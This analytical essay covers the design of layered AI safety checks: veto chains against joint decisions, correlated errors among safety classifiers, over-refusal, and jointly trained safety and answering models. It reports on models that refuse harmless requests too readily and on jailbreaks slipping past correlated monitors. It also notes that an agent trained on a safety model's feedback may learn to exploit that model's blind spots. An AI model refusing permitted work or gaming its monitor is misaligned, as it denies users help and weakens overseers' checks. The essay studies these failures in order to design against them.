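Several accurate checks can have a high combined error rate, depending on whether they err on the same requests. Suppose three safety checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and miss 10% of harmful ones, and any one of them can block a request. If their errors are independent, the three together block 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of harmless requests and miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of harmful ones. If they always err on the same requests, two of the checks are redundant, and the combined rates stay at 2% and 10%.

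### Vetoes, votes and single approvals

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compared organisations in which fallible people approve or reject projects. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A committee accepts a project if at least $k$ of its $n$ members approve it. If each member approves a certain kind of project with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of acceptance is

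$$h = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

With $k = n$ this is the hierarchy's result, $p^n$, and with $k = 1$ it is the polyarchy's, $1-(1-p)^n$. A chain of vetoes works like a hierarchy. For the three checks above, the rules give very different results:

| Approvals needed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| All three (hierarchy) | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three (committee) | 0.12% | 2.8% |
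| Any one (polyarchy) | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

The best rule depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Leaving out the cost of the checks themselves, Sah and Stiglitz's formula amounts to maximizing

$$h_1 - \beta\, h_2, \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{share harmful} \times \text{cost of answering one}}{\text{share harmless} \times \text{value of answering one}}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the chances that the system answers a harmless and a harmful request. Requiring three approvals instead of two blocks another 5.8% of harmless requests and stops another 2.7% of harmful ones, so it is worthwhile if $\beta$ is above 2.13. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, answering it would have to do over 2,100 times as much damage as answering a harmless one does good. A company could believe that about biological weapons, but hardly about swearing.

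A layered system doesn't have to give each layer a veto. In Anthropic's two-stage check for hacking, for example, either the probe or the classifier can let a request through, as in a polyarchy. The probe therefore has to flag requests readily, or the system will miss too much hacking.

A hierarchy saves work because later levels don't process requests that earlier ones reject, but it saves little when nearly all requests are harmless. In the example, a harmless request goes through an average of 2.94 checks instead of 3. These checks must also run one after another, while the members of a committee can work at the same time.

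### Checks that fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Layers add a lot of protection if they fail independently. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), five independent safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if one case in 10,000 triggers a weakness that all five share, the true failure rate is about a million times higher.

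For two checks that each miss a share $m$ of harmful requests, with a correlation of $\varphi$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), an earlier study of seven jailbreak defences found positive correlations in all 15 pairs it could measure, from 0.30 to 0.75. When two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests ($m$ = 10%), 1% would get past both if the checks were independent, but 3.7% to 7.8% would at those correlations.

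Building the checks separately doesn't make them independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a recent study of programs written by twelve language models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

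Using models from several companies doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped most among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. Neither paper tested safety classifiers, but many safety classifiers are language models. Checks are more likely to make independent errors if they use different evidence, such as the text of a request, the user's verified identity and a fixed limit on what an AI agent may do.

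### Parts that work well alone

Platforms such as YouTube and Pinterest choose recommendations in two stages. Fast models called nominators pick a few candidates from a huge catalogue, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses among them. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth et al., 2021) studies what happens when engineers train these parts separately. Training the ranker alone usually works well, but training the nominators alone can leave the whole system no better than random recommendations, no matter how much data it gets.

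One of their examples has three items with average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator can offer only the 0.25 item, and another chooses between the other two. The second nominator's model uses only some of the items' features, so its predictions for the worst and best items must be equal and opposite. When trained on all three items, it predicts −0.375 for the worst and 0.375 for the best. It correctly predicts 0.5 for the middle item and nominates that one, so the ranker never receives the best item. Training this nominator only on its own two items would fix the mistake, but in another example that approach fails and training on all the items works.

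A safety classifier that screens requests can do similar damage. If it blocks a dual-use question, the answering model can't give the careful partial answer that would have been acceptable. The classifier's accuracy at labelling requests doesn't measure this loss, and better training of the answering model can't prevent it.

Two stages can still be better than one. In the researchers' experiments, two-stage systems beat single-stage systems built from the same simple models as the nominators, because the ranker could use information that those models lacked. They also improved the nominators by training them together, along with a component that learned which nominator should handle which items. On Amazon product data, this usually gave better recommendations than dividing the items at random, but they didn't test it on a working platform.

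Separate parts also become harder to improve once they depend on each other. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues sum up Google's experience as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They warn that making one component more accurate can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the other components.

For instance, suppose two safety classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. One team retrains its classifier and lowers its miss rate to 8%. But the requests it still misses are unusual jailbreaks, and a quarter of them also get past the other classifier. The combined miss rate is now 2%, up from 1%.

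Another danger is what Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose a safety classifier's scores are twice the true probability of harm, and the team that prepares training data discards any conversation scoring above 0.6. The team is then discarding conversations with a true probability above 0.3. When the safety team corrects the scores, the same rule lets in conversations with probabilities of up to 0.6. Sculley and colleagues recommend controlling access to a signal and keeping a frozen version that other teams can use until they have tested the new one.

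### The two designs compared

The table compares a pure unified design with a pure chain of vetoes. Real systems usually fall somewhere between them.

| Criterion | One joint decision | Separate vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of shared information | Combines all the scores | Each check passes on only yes or no |
| Borderline cases | Can weigh a small risk against a large benefit | A tiny difference in one score can decide the outcome |
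| Resistance to one model's failure | One badly wrong score can outweigh the others | Other checks can still stop a harmful answer, but one faulty check can block harmless ones |
| Speed of updates | A change may require retraining or new weights | A team can change its own check quickly, but has to retest the combination |
| Ease of audit | Reviewers have to work out each score's influence | The records identify the check that blocked |
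| Clear responsibility | The owner of the combined rule answers for the result | Each check has an owner, but the total error rate may not |

This loss of information can lead a system to allow risky requests or block ordinary ones. Suppose two independent detectors each block a request when their evidence makes harm at least ten times as likely as usual. If each finds evidence that makes harm five times as likely, both allow the request, although their combined evidence makes harm about 25 times as likely. If one instead finds evidence that makes harm 12 times as likely and the other finds evidence that makes it one-tenth as likely, the first blocks the request even though the combined risk is close to normal. A joint decision would get both cases right if the scores were accurate.

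Vetoes protect better against harmful answers than against unnecessary refusals. If one of three layers with a veto starts approving everything, the other two still catch most harmful requests. If it starts blocking everything, the whole service stops because the other two can't overrule it.

Separate checks also add less accountability than they seem to. A company can easily find out which check blocked a question about bleach, but the total number of wrongful refusals depends on all the checks and how they overlap. Sah and Stiglitz note that the more people have to approve a decision, the less any one of them matters. A company that uses vetoes therefore still needs someone to be responsible for the combined error rate.

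### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks can use a joint calculation because they can put a price on most losses and later see whether borrowers repaid. AI developers often can't do either. The right threshold for blocking depends on how many times worse it is to answer a harmful request than to block a harmless one. If two estimates of that ratio differ a thousandfold, the thresholds differ by about as much, and a developer who can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth can't use the calculation to choose between them.

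Expected values also suit banks because losses on thousands of loans average out. Millions of useful answers wouldn't offset a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. For the gravest harms, this favours a fixed veto over weighing harm against helpfulness.

Outcomes are harder to observe too. A lender usually knows within a year or two whether a loan went bad, but a developer seldom learns whether someone used an answer to hurt anyone. The developer therefore can't easily check whether requests with an estimated 1% risk are harmful one time in a hundred.

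A developer can have its model answer a blocked request privately and ask reviewers to judge whether the answer was dangerous. This gives developers one advantage over banks, which can't observe whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid the loan.

A model also has more options than a lender, whose basic choice is to approve or decline. A bank can offer a smaller loan, but a fraudster won't repay that either. A model can often leave out the dangerous detail and still give most of the help. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of being harmful. A full answer is worth 1 if the request is benign and −99 if it is harmful, while a partial answer is worth 0.6 and −5. The expected values are −1.0 for the full answer, about +0.5 for the partial answer and 0 for a refusal. A veto that can only allow or block the full answer rules out the partial answer, which has the highest expected value.

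The banking experience is therefore most useful for everyday conflicts, where errors are frequent, limited and visible to reviewers. It is less useful for rare disasters, although banks also keep some checks outside the calculation.

### Shared rules, labels and thresholds

Companies can get some of the benefits of a joint decision without merging their models. For example, every team can simply work from one written set of rules, so that the safety classifier doesn't block what the answering model's rules allow. When teams disagree about a type of request, the owner of the rules decides and changes the text.

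*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing the classifier's veto and letting the answering model settle the disagreement in each conversation. The classifier labels a request and explains any concern in a sentence or two. If the request looks harmful, the system adds the explanation to it, and the answering model replies under its usual rules. In one of the paper's examples, the model responds to the advice by writing a romantic scene without explicit content, where a veto would have produced a refusal.

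Their classifier correctly handled 95% of harmless and 86% of harmful requests. On the same tests, Llama Guard 4, a widely used classifier from Meta, correctly handled 64% of harmless and 94% of harmful requests. Adding the advice increased response time by 2–3% when one request in 1,000 was harmful and by 8–10% when one in ten was. But Huang and colleagues support their claim of fewer refusals mainly with examples, and their main comparisons of answer quality covered honesty and noisy text, not safety. If a jailbreak makes the answering model ignore the advice, nothing else in this design stops the answer.

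Teams can also share labels. If one team labels a refusal "safe" and another labels it "unhelpful", both labels may be right, but neither shows whether the refusal was a mistake. A shared scheme would mark each answer as unsafe, over-refusing or acceptable. When raters disagree, a reviewer from neither team can apply the written rules to choose the label.

Sharing the classifier itself is riskier. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a safety model that also supplies the feedback for training an AI agent. This reduces conflicts between training and later checks, but the agent may learn to exploit the safety model's blind spots. If the same model then checks the agent in use, its approval is weak evidence of safety because the agent was trained to win that approval.

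Teams should also set thresholds together. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared safety classifiers' scores with how often the classifiers were right. The average gap ranged from about 9 to 26 percentage points, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things in two classifiers.

Even with accurate scores, a team can't choose a good threshold for one check without knowing what the others do. To keep the total rate of wrongful blocks at 2%, a team using three vetoes can allow each one a rate of only 0.67% if their errors are independent, but 2% if they all wrongly block the same requests. To measure how much the errors overlap, the team has to run every check on every request in a shared test set, including requests that another check has already blocked.

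The joint test also shows where extra caution is most useful. Suppose a stricter threshold on either of two classifiers would wrongly block 100 more harmless test requests. Classifier A would catch 30 more harmful requests, but other checks already stop 25 of them. Classifier B would catch 20 more, of which other checks already stop 5. Tightening B is the better choice because it would stop 15 harmful requests that now get through, compared with 5 for A, even though A improves more when each classifier is tested alone. Someone with authority over both teams has to make this decision, because it requires A's team to give up an improvement in its own results.

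### Disagreement logs and reserved vetoes

A disagreement log records cases in which one part of the system approves an answer and another objects. Reviewers could regularly read a sample, for instance of blocked answers with high helpfulness scores. If the rules are clear, the reviewer decides which part was wrong and sends the case to the team responsible for that part; otherwise, the reviewer sends it to the owner of the rules. Earlier research has found that disagreement between models can reveal contradictory or vague rules.

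A log can't reveal mistakes that every part makes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of cases on which all the checks agree.

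A company can keep a few vetoes for harms that it isn't willing to trade against helpfulness, such as help with biological weapons. The veto's owner settles any disagreement, and other teams can ask to change the rule but can't outvote the owner in a particular case. Each veto should be narrow, because every additional one can wrongly block more requests. If a harm is serious but not catastrophic, the check could trigger a partial answer or a fallback instead.

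Launch decisions need equally clear rules. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's testers could object to the model's tone, but the company released the update because user metrics were good. A veto helps only if the company decides in advance who may use it and what evidence is enough to justify it.

### Training the safety and answering models together

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to work together, both starting as copies of Llama 3.1-8B. The answering model drafts a reply, and the feedback model judges whether the draft is unsafe or refuses too much. If so, the feedback model suggests changes. The answering model writes the final version.

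In training, a language model judge gives the answering model a reward of 1 if its reply is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f = \alpha\,\big(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}\big)\,L + \lambda L + \gamma F$$

The term in brackets is the change in the answering model's reward after the feedback. $L$ is 1 if the feedback model labelled the draft correctly, $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format, and $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. When the change was not multiplied by $L$, the feedback model's labels became less accurate during training. The researchers first trained the feedback model alone, then both models together with $\lambda$ set to zero.

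They compared the result with several other systems, two of which used Llama Guard 4 as a veto. For each system, the table shows the percentage of attacks that led to an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets, and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused, averaged over two.

| System | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original model with veto | 9.0 | 29.8 |
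| Answering model trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| The same with veto | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two models without training | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Only the feedback model trained | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| Both models trained together | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Joint training did best on both measures. Most of the reduction in over-refusal came from training the answering model, since training it alone achieved 8.6%. The feedback model mainly improved safety, without the extra refusals that the veto caused.

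The veto's results also show correlated failures. It stopped 66% of the original model's unsafe answers but only 57% of those from the model trained alone. If it had stopped 66% of both, the trained model with the veto would have given 4.1% unsafe answers instead of 5.3%. The attacks that still worked after training were apparently also harder for the veto to recognise.

On difficult prompts, the feedback model's labels agreed with the judge's only 61–70% of the time. It would have made many mistakes as a veto, but because it only gave advice, its errors usually led to no more than an unnecessary revision. It intervened on 6.7% of ordinary requests, down from 42.6% before training.

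Some of the improvement may be specific to the tests, because two of the five test sets came from the same collections as the training prompts. On FORTRESS, which the researchers didn't train on, joint training still gave fewer unsafe answers than training with a veto (6.2% against 8.4%). Joint training's over-refusal rate was 5.4%, about the same as the 5.2% when the answering model was trained alone.

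In this system, the judge's labels settle conflicts during training, and the answering model determines the final response after deployment. The two models are adapted to each other, so replacing one may mean retraining the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a separate classifier is more flexible when safety standards change. The two models also share a common origin, so they may have some of the same weaknesses.

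Later research has extended joint training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains three roles together, one to write attacks, one to answer them and one to evaluate the answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) gives a single model two opposing roles. It rewards the model for exploring harmful interpretations of a dangerous request while it reasons, and separately for giving a safe final answer. The aim is for the model to work out whether an ambiguous request is dangerous instead of refusing as soon as it sees an alarming word.

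When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of both rewards to the whole output, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless requests got worse. Giving each part of the output its own reward made training stable. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal about as well as an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. The reward for the final answer settles the conflict between the two roles. But if the model doesn't follow its harmful reasoning with a safe answer, only a check outside the model can block that answer.
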